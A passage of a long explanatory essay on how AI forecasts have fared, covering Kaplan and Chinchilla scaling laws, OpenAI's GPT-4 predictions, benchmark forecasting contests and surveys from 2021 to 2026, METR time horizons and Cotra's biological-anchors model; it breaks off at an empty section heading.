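Kaplan and colleagues found that developers with ten times the computing power should make a model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text, a prediction that researchers soon tested. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computing power. They thought the earlier team had gone wrong partly by using the same training schedule for every run. The schedule gradually reduces how much the model changes at each step, so a run that stops before its schedule ends looks worse than one planned to be short. This made training on less data look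 less effective than it was. Many of the earlier models were also very small.

The new rule implied that Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, would have performed better at a quarter of the size with four times as much training text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this directly by training such a model, Chinchilla, with the same computing budget. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on the knowledge test MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

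Other researchers have since checked the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports problems with one of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used, but a corrected version agrees with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rederives the usual rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter.

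The correction was valuable but modest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that following the new rule instead of the old one gave the same benefit as multiplying computing power by 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and by 4 for the largest models of 2022. If computing power grows fourfold a year, even the larger gain equals one year's growth.

Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size, which showed that "larger models perform better" was too loose a claim. The result also contradicted the claim that "big models may be more important than big data", but it still supported the claim that more computing power, used well, gives a better model.

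The revision also removed most of the reason to expect a limit that Kaplan and colleagues had predicted. Under their rule, training data grew so slowly with computing power that the predicted loss would eventually fall below the lowest loss that amount of data allowed. They calculated that this contradiction would appear at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 had used 3,640. They guessed that language models of this type might reach their best possible performance there. But if data grows as the square root of computing power, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the same formula for data has the lowest possible loss falling with an exponent of about 0.048. The predicted loss falls with an exponent of 0.050, so the contradiction nearly disappears. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, used about 440,000 petaflop/s-days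 and still performed better than the smaller versions.

### Forecasting GPT-4

The best-documented forecast from a scaling law is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power to predict GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of code. The prediction was very accurate. This was a long extrapolation, since computing power that grows fourfold a year takes more than six years to grow by a factor of 10,000, but OpenAI kept the training method the same throughout.

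OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write a correct short program, an ability that matters to users. It set aside the 15 hardest problems in the HumanEval test and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It based its forecasts on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

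Extending the trend would have given the wrong forecast for a third result. Larger models had been doing worse on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern. OpenAI published all these forecasts together with the outcomes, so outsiders can't tell whether it made others that failed.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) had described this combination of predictable overall loss and unpredictable particular abilities a year earlier. In one example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. A forecaster who had seen only the results for the smallest models would have had little reason to expect 80%.

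*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers a partial explanation. On some tasks, performance stays at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, and then it improves. If so, a scaling law can predict when a model will cross a known threshold, but not where there are thresholds that no model has crossed yet.

In May 2022, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* listed expectations about AI abilities and their effects over the next two years, which Gwern later annotated. One was that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest model that uses all its parameters for every token. That seems to have held among models whose size is public. Another was that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later and competitors rushed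 to follow. Gwern now calls this the most important wrong prediction on the list. Gwern had also underestimated how companies would respond to a success in 2020, when Gwern doubted that there would be an arms race.

### Whose direction held

The advocates of scale were right about the direction. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5, and placed in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had placed in the bottom tenth. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from learning to predict text, and that later training on human feedback made little difference to them. These findings were close to what Kaplan and colleagues and Gwern had expected, and came a year after Marcus's essay about deep learning hitting a wall.

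Common sense was also within deep learning's scope. GPT-4 got 95.3% on a test of reasoning about everyday events and 96.3% on a set of grade-school science questions closely resembling the exam Marcus had proposed. On WinoGrande it got 87.5%, while people get about 94%. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so it's unclear how it compares with Gwern's 10 trillion parameters. Marcus's shelf-building robot still appears to be some way off.

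Marcus had also warned that if driverless cars disappointed, the whole field might suffer a sharp drop in popularity and funding. Driverless cars missed their deadlines, but investment in AI grew enormously.

Marcus did much better on reliability. OpenAI warned in its GPT-4 report that the model "hallucinates" facts, makes reasoning errors and can be confidently wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before training on human feedback, and much better after it. This supports Marcus's claim that size alone does little for truthfulness on such questions. But the improvement came from further training of the same network, not from the symbol manipulation he recommended.

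OpenAI also reported that GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right before the later training, but matched it less well afterwards. This suggests that confident errors depend partly on how a company trains its model, so they are poor evidence of a fundamental limit. Still, anyone who predicted in 2022 that the leading models of 2026 would confidently state falsehoods was right.

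Marcus wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would raise the essay's concerns again. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That forecast is still unresolved, and it is easier to defend than the 2022 suggestion that scaling might already be reaching its limits.

### When the cause turns out to be different

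GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American high school mathematics contest in which a blank answer sheet earns 37.5. Two years later, AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though larger model size was not the main reason for the improvement.

In January 2025 DeepSeek took a model it had already built and trained it further by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a harder American contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with no increase in the model's size.

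OpenAI's models from early 2025 allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. GPT-4.5 was its largest model so far but did not reason at length before answering. The o3-mini model was small and did:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics contest | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38% | 63% | 15% |

Making the model larger still helped with both mathematics and facts, and it helped more with facts, where the small model did badly. But reinforcement learning and longer reasoning improved mathematics far more than size did. They probably account for most of the progress in mathematics since 2023 and much of the progress in programming, where a computer can also check the answers. Their exact share can't be measured, because both methods need a capable model to start with.

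How much this matters depends on what each person predicted. Sutton's claim was about methods that use computation, specifically learning and search. Reinforcement learning is a form of learning, and trying out several lines of reasoning before answering is a kind of search, so he deserves full credit. Kaplan and colleagues predicted that larger models would have a lower loss and perform better, without claiming that nothing else would help, and both predictions came true.

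Gwern's strong hypothesis, that sophisticated behaviour would emerge from simply training larger networks, explains only part of the later progress. Gwern also identified the other cause, reinforcement learning, in the same 2020 essay, which imagined a much larger model at the centre of an agent that learns by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, including coding. Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would start a race to build such an agent and doubted that anyone would pursue it soon, but in October 2025 added the note "Roughly, yes".

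Sceptics should be judged by the same standard. Marcus was right that reasoning needed something besides larger text predictors, but the addition that worked was not the one he proposed, so he deserves credit at most for the diagnosis. The systems that won Olympiad gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without the formal proof software that DeepMind had used a year earlier. Marcus could answer that many chatbots are now hybrids because they write and run ordinary programs. He had already argued in Nautilus that AlphaGo was a hybrid because it combined a neural network with a search method from the 1950s. With a definition that broad, it is hard to think of a successful system that would count against him.

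A directional forecast comes true or fails whatever the cause, but the cause affects how far to trust the same person's next forecast. In 2023, someone who believed that only size mattered would have expected models to improve slowly at mathematics, and a company that acted on this belief would have spent its money on the wrong kind of training. A forecaster who wants credit for the explanation can turn it into a separate prediction, such as "A model trained with ten times the computing power, and no other changes, will solve half of these problems." OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 were of this kind, because they held the training method fixed and changed only the scale.

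## Forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss because it decided how to train GPT-4. An outsider forecasting the best score on a benchmark has to guess what every lab will try by a given date and whether it will work. Benchmark forecasts are easy to check, though, because most can be compared with the actual score within a year or two.

### Four benchmarks in 2021

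In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU, the knowledge test, and MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The other two test vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a program can recognize what is happening in short videos, and the adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests whether it can recognize what is in pictures altered slightly to fool it.

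Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above it |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the ranges had been the right width and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

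The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the Hypermind forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt found even that much progress hard to believe. When his group released the dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. He suspects that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters, but nobody had recorded those researchers' forecasts.

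The size of the MATH miss depended on the timing of one announcement. Google published the results of Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The timing only partly excuses the forecast, because a 90% range should allow for sudden jumps. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

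The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, spread over four years. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, with no limit on the range. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

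Eli Lifland, a contestant whose MATH forecast was also far off, warned against drawing large conclusions from a few results. He noted in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that an earlier analysis of Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters there had made the opposite error, expecting more AI progress than occurred.

### The second year

By 30 June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's own forecasts from July 2022 did well this time. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with himself, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters in a large 2022 tournament, with the Hypermind forecasters last. At one point Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had published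 a calculation that combining two existing methods should give 74.2%.

Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check it as well as the forecasts. He had expected the gains on MMLU to come mainly from larger models, and they did. For MATH, he had listed most of the causes that mattered but had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data too.

His rules also affected the result. They banned calculators, because a program that can try a thousand values and pick the one that works doesn't need to be good at mathematics. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3% on MATH in August 2023, but its score didn't count under this rule. At least one participant skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before it became public.

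The original forecast for June 2025 was a score of 52% on MATH. In January 2025, a DeepSeek model scored 97.3% on a sample of 500 MATH problems.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast AI progress, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and to try to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

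| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in language models caused all four of these surprises, so the surprises are not independent. But the experts did better on every one.

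The climate questions suggest that experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI because they expected faster progress, rather than because they understood their field better. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where it made them more wrong. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical.

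### Gold at the Olympiad

The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise of the four, and other people had forecast it too. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance, for a logarithmic score of 5.4 bits, and the experts gave it 8.6%, for a score of 3.5 bits. Yudkowsky did better than both in his bet with Christiano, although he made his forecast in 2021, before Minerva. Christiano's probability was almost the same as the experts'.

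After the MATH result in 2022, Metaculus users cut their estimate of the time until AI would win Olympiad gold from about ten years to about seven. A mathematician commenting on Steinhardt's post found the change surprisingly small. AI systems won gold in three years rather than seven, a pace multiplier of 2.3. At the 2026 contest, several systems got full marks.

### Why simple rules were hard to beat

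Individual forecasters in the tournament could not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or continuing the recent trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a rule that always predicts nothing unusual will happen is right nearly every time. Suppose a careful forecaster gives each of 20 rare events a 5% chance, and a rule gives them all 0%. If none happens, the rule has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster has 0.0025. If one happens, the forecaster scores slightly better, with 0.0475 against the rule's 0.05. The rule therefore looks best when no rare events happen, and three years is a short time to observe them.

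*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a similar earlier result from politics, a long study in which experts predicted outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. It also notes that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular over long periods, which gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

The tournament result combines all the topics, so it does not mean that either rule would have worked for AI. "No change" would have been a very inaccurate forecast for MATH. Trend extrapolation would have been difficult too, because few past scores were available in early 2022.

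Taking the median of the forecasters' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancel out. The median did slightly better than a forecast of "no change", though the evidence for that is weak, and it did not beat the trend. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions did much worse, with typical accuracy at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

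### Accuracy now and views of the far future

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views about long-run catastrophe to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero.

There are several likely reasons. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of a person's accuracy, which weakens any correlation. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and correctly forecasting the price of hydrogen is little evidence that someone understands AI. People who expect an AI catastrophe and people who don't can also make the same near-term forecasts, as in the dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

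More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### A tournament with no overall bias

An earlier set of forecasts looked much less one-sided. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run a tournament of 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each true value fell within the crowd's forecast. If the crowd is unbiased, a tenth of the true values should fall in the top tenth of its forecasts, a tenth in the bottom tenth, and so on. The results across all the questions were consistent with this.

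But the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though this could have been chance. The overall result doesn't show the underestimate of benchmark scores, which was the error that mattered most for forecasting what AI can do.

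The questions on which the crowd was too optimistic may be weak evidence about AI. Some were about the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of new papers over about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

About 70% of the crowd's forecasts beat one that spread the probability evenly over all the allowed answers, which Prieto describes as narrowly better than chance. A well-informed forecaster can have a similar rate. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat an even spread only two times in three, because unlikely totals sometimes come up. However, the crowd also scored well below its average for numerical questions on other subjects. Its forecasts were no less accurate two years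 ahead than less than one year ahead, and questions with more forecasters did not get better answers.

### The survey of 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 took part. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or social media. They were mostly junior, and they expected AI to advance fast: half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI published the results:

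| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 is a human expert baseline) | About 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
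| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The starting scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified rose during the survey because OpenAI announced a new model, o3, in December 2024.

The respondents forecast benchmark scores much more accurately than the forecasters of 2021 and 2022 had. Their nearly perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck, though, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The median was about 30% below the result among those who answered before o3, who had seen too little, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, who had overreacted.

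Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Many respondents thought labs would be reluctant to report high hacking scores because this would attract scrutiny, but the labs reported them anyway.

The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

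Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the others did. Their predictions were no more accurate, and those who expected human-level AI later did slightly better. As in the 2022 tournament, a year of results did little to show whose longer-term forecasts were right.

Only 58% of the 80% ranges that entrants gave for revenue contained the true figure. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third out of the 421 entrants, predicted about $17 billion, which was too low by nearly half. She also overestimated progress on most of the benchmarks. She remarked that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI will be.

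### Forecasts for 2026

Several forecasts for 2026 were out of date within months, especially those for METR's *time horizon*. METR gives AI systems tasks for which it has measured or estimated how long a skilled person would take. It then calculates the task length at which a system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. The 80% horizon is much shorter. In August 2025, GPT-5 from OpenAI had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

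One reader took those 25 minutes as strong evidence against the fast growth in the scenario AI 2027, whose curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. The reader was right about that deadline, since the best 80% horizon was still 1.5 hours the following April, but the next jump came quickly.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the best 80% horizon by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had grown more than sevenfold in nine months, doubling about every three months.

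The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives the panel's forecasts of when the 80% horizon will reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from the Mythos figure, it would reach eight hours by early 2027, so the experts' date implied a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts this time, so they seem to have learned since 2022.

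Cotra published her own forecasts on 14 January 2026. Her median for the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours. By 5 March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after the previous record-holder. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her forecast was already much too conservative. But METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true horizon could have been barely above the previous record or far above her median.

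She had also predicted what AI would be able to do by December. She listed five tasks that she thought it had about an 80% chance of managing, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August she checked them:

| | About 80% likely | About 20% likely | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Match top players at the new Slay the Spire 2 | Easier task done, harder one not |
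| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Write a publishable paper in a top journal | Easier task done, harder one disputed |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Easier task probably done, harder one not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Neither done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Easier task unclear, wedding far off |

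Cotra thought the mathematics paper was "beaten in spirit" because AI had found the proofs, but other people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. She judged that AI was reaching these tasks 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that her list was biased toward tasks that are easy to specify, because she could forecast those clearly, and that such tasks are easier for AI.

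### Right drivers, low numbers

In October 2026, Todd reviewed how his directional forecast and several numerical ones had fared. In the directional forecast, made in March 2025, he argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more text with more computing power, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and building software around them that lets them act as agents. All four have kept working so far.

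He deserves some credit for this, because many people accused him of believing AI companies' hype. If each of the four drivers independently had an 80% chance of continuing, the chance that all four would continue was 41%, so being right would be worth 1.3 bits. But he didn't say how little progress would count as a driver no longer working, and it is not yet 2028.

The numbers he gave alongside the argument were mostly too low. He says that about three were on track and three or four too slow. He made more formal forecasts after he joined the expert panel that August:

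| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours | On track in October |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion | Perhaps too high |

His FrontierMath figure was higher than most of the panel's but lower than the 40% that the AI Digest respondents had predicted for a year earlier. This suggests that the choice of forecasters can matter as much as when they are asked.

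Most forecasters who worked from trends also expected too little revenue. Cotra's median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. But Todd and most others were right that AI would not yet have large effects on total output or employment.

### Straight lines and S-curves

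A benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it usually follows an S-shape. It rises slowly while AI fails at nearly everything, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. To compare progress at different points on the curve, it helps to convert the score p into *odds*, the number of right answers for each wrong one:

odds = p / (1 − p)

If the odds double at regular intervals, a score that starts at 2% goes to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. The first doubling adds only two percentage points, while the one from 40% adds 17. Someone who draws a straight line through the first few scores will greatly underestimate the later ones.

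Todd says he made this mistake by not fully appreciating that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

Measuring scores in odds also changes how large some of the errors look. On Cybench, the AI Digest respondents expected the odds of success to triple, but the odds rose more than eightfold. On SWE-bench Verified, scores were already past the steepest part of the curve at 71.7%, although some respondents expected a rapid rise because they thought scores had reached the steep part. Reaching 88% would have required the odds to nearly triple, but they rose by only two-thirds.

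S-curves explain less about MATH, because the Hypermind forecasters did not assume that scores would rise in a straight line. They expected 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% in successive years, which means the odds of a correct answer would roughly double each year. In the first year the odds rose almost fourteenfold, nearly all of it on the day Minerva was released. In the second year the odds slightly more than doubled, so the forecasters had the speed about right apart from that one jump.

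An S-curve would also have predicted too low a score for FrontierMath in 2026. During 2025 the best score rose from 24%, as reported by OpenAI, to 40.7%. An S-curve that continued this growth in the odds would have given about 55% by September 2026, and a straight line would have given 53%. The actual score was 94%, so the error arose mainly because progress sped up.

### Old starting values

The three companies' final revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast in the AI Digest survey, and an outdated starting figure caused roughly half the error. The survey gave respondents a combined revenue of $4.7 billion a year, which included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, or about 1.36 times as much. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times from the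 survey's figure, but it grew nearly 4.8 times from Epoch AI's, a difference of a factor of 1.40.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake with MATH. Their first forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, because they had missed Minerva's score of 50%, which the AI experts had noticed. Anyone could have corrected this error by looking up the latest result.

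The tournament's spending forecasts started too low and grew too slowly. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters started from $35 million for the most expensive training run and expected this to grow by 6 to 11% a year. Epoch started from $60 million and estimated growth of 34 to 91% a year. After eight years, the superforecasters' highest rate gives about $80 million, while Epoch's range runs from about $620 million to almost $11 billion. At least one training run has already cost more than $1 billion. Some tournament teams had argued that costs had been stable for years and that companies were cutting back.

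### Which trend to continue

"Extend the trend" isn't a complete instruction when there are two trends. From 2019 to 2025, METR's 50% time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. In 2025 alone it doubled roughly every 3.5 months, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Starting from the record of 4 hours 49 minutes in late November 2025, the choice makes a large difference by the end of 2026:

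| Doubling time | 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 17 hours |
| 4 months | 46 hours |
| 3.5 months | 63 hours |

Cotra began with the slow trend and raised her median to 24 hours because the faster recent trend might continue. Todd also often forecast halfway between the two. This is reasonable when it's unclear whether a fast year was luck. But if progress follows one trend or the other, a forecast in the middle will be too high or too low. A wider range, or a separate probability for each trend, would have shown what they were unsure of.

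Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in measured time horizons might partly reflect systems passing through this easier range.

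*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. At a doubling time of four months, an error that large equals almost five months of progress. A forecast of the growth rate can therefore be scored more reliably than a forecast that the horizon will reach 24 hours.

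In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". AI did worse on the judgment tasks than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Cotra had pointed out in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon accurately and that these would change what the measurement meant, but she had decided not to think too hard about this.

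## Dates for human-level AI and how they have moved since 2020

Most forecasts of human-level AI give dates that are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet, but there are other ways to examine them. If a date comes from a calculation, some of the inputs may already have turned out right or wrong. If the forecaster also predicted intermediate steps, some of those should have happened by now. Most forecasters also change their dates, which shows how they respond to news.

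### What revisions can reveal

Forecasters who expect to be more confident next month should be more confident now. In symbols, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later:

p(now) = E[p(later)]

Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 and is waiting for a new model. If there is an even chance that the model will impress them enough to raise their forecast to 60%, a disappointing model should lower it to 20%. If they would still say 40% after a disappointment, they should already be saying 50%. The direction of a good forecaster's revisions is therefore unpredictable, although the revisions can be large.

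The same rule limits how much a forecast should move in total. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, counted until the answer is known, should add up to p(1 − p) on average, where p is the first probability. For someone who starts at 50%, that average is 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 20%, 60%, 20% and back to 60% has already accumulated 0.57. That could happen once by bad luck, but someone who does it on many questions is overreacting.

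Median dates don't follow the rule exactly. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, so the median wait is about 13.5 years. If a year passes without the event, the median wait is still 13.5 years, so the median date has moved a year later even though nothing surprising has happened. A date that slips slowly later is therefore not a sign of error, though one that keeps moving earlier is harder to explain this way.

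### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that the methods of 2020 would be enough to build it, given sufficient computing power, and asked when somebody could afford that much. The calculation goes roughly like this:

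1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Cotra used about 10^15 operations per second, and assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many to run.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model, using six "anchors". The lowest starts from what one brain does while growing up, about 10^24 operations. The highest is what all nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10^41. Three others extrapolate from existing neural networks, with different assumptions about how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well. The sixth starts from the size of the human genome.
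3. Weight the anchors by plausibility. The three neural-network anchors got 65% between them, and 10% went to the possibility that none of the six would be enough.
4. Reduce the requirement over time, because better algorithms halve it every two to three years.
5. Forecast what a developer can afford. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years or so, and spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion by 2025, then doubles every two years until it hits 1% of US output.
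6. For each year, work out the chance that the affordable amount exceeds the requirement.

That chance passed 50% in about 2050. After 2025, steps 4 and 5 together multiply the effective computing power available by about 2.5 each year, so each tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by about two and a half years. The lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 factors of ten, enough to move the date by more than forty years.

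Yudkowsky replied in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the brain's computation tells us little about how much an AI needs, because an AI would work differently and future discoveries could change the requirement enormously. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a forecast of 2050 fit the old joke that AI is always thirty years away. He thought the date was too late but wouldn't name another. Karnofsky answered that the model was more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year.

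### Which inputs were wrong

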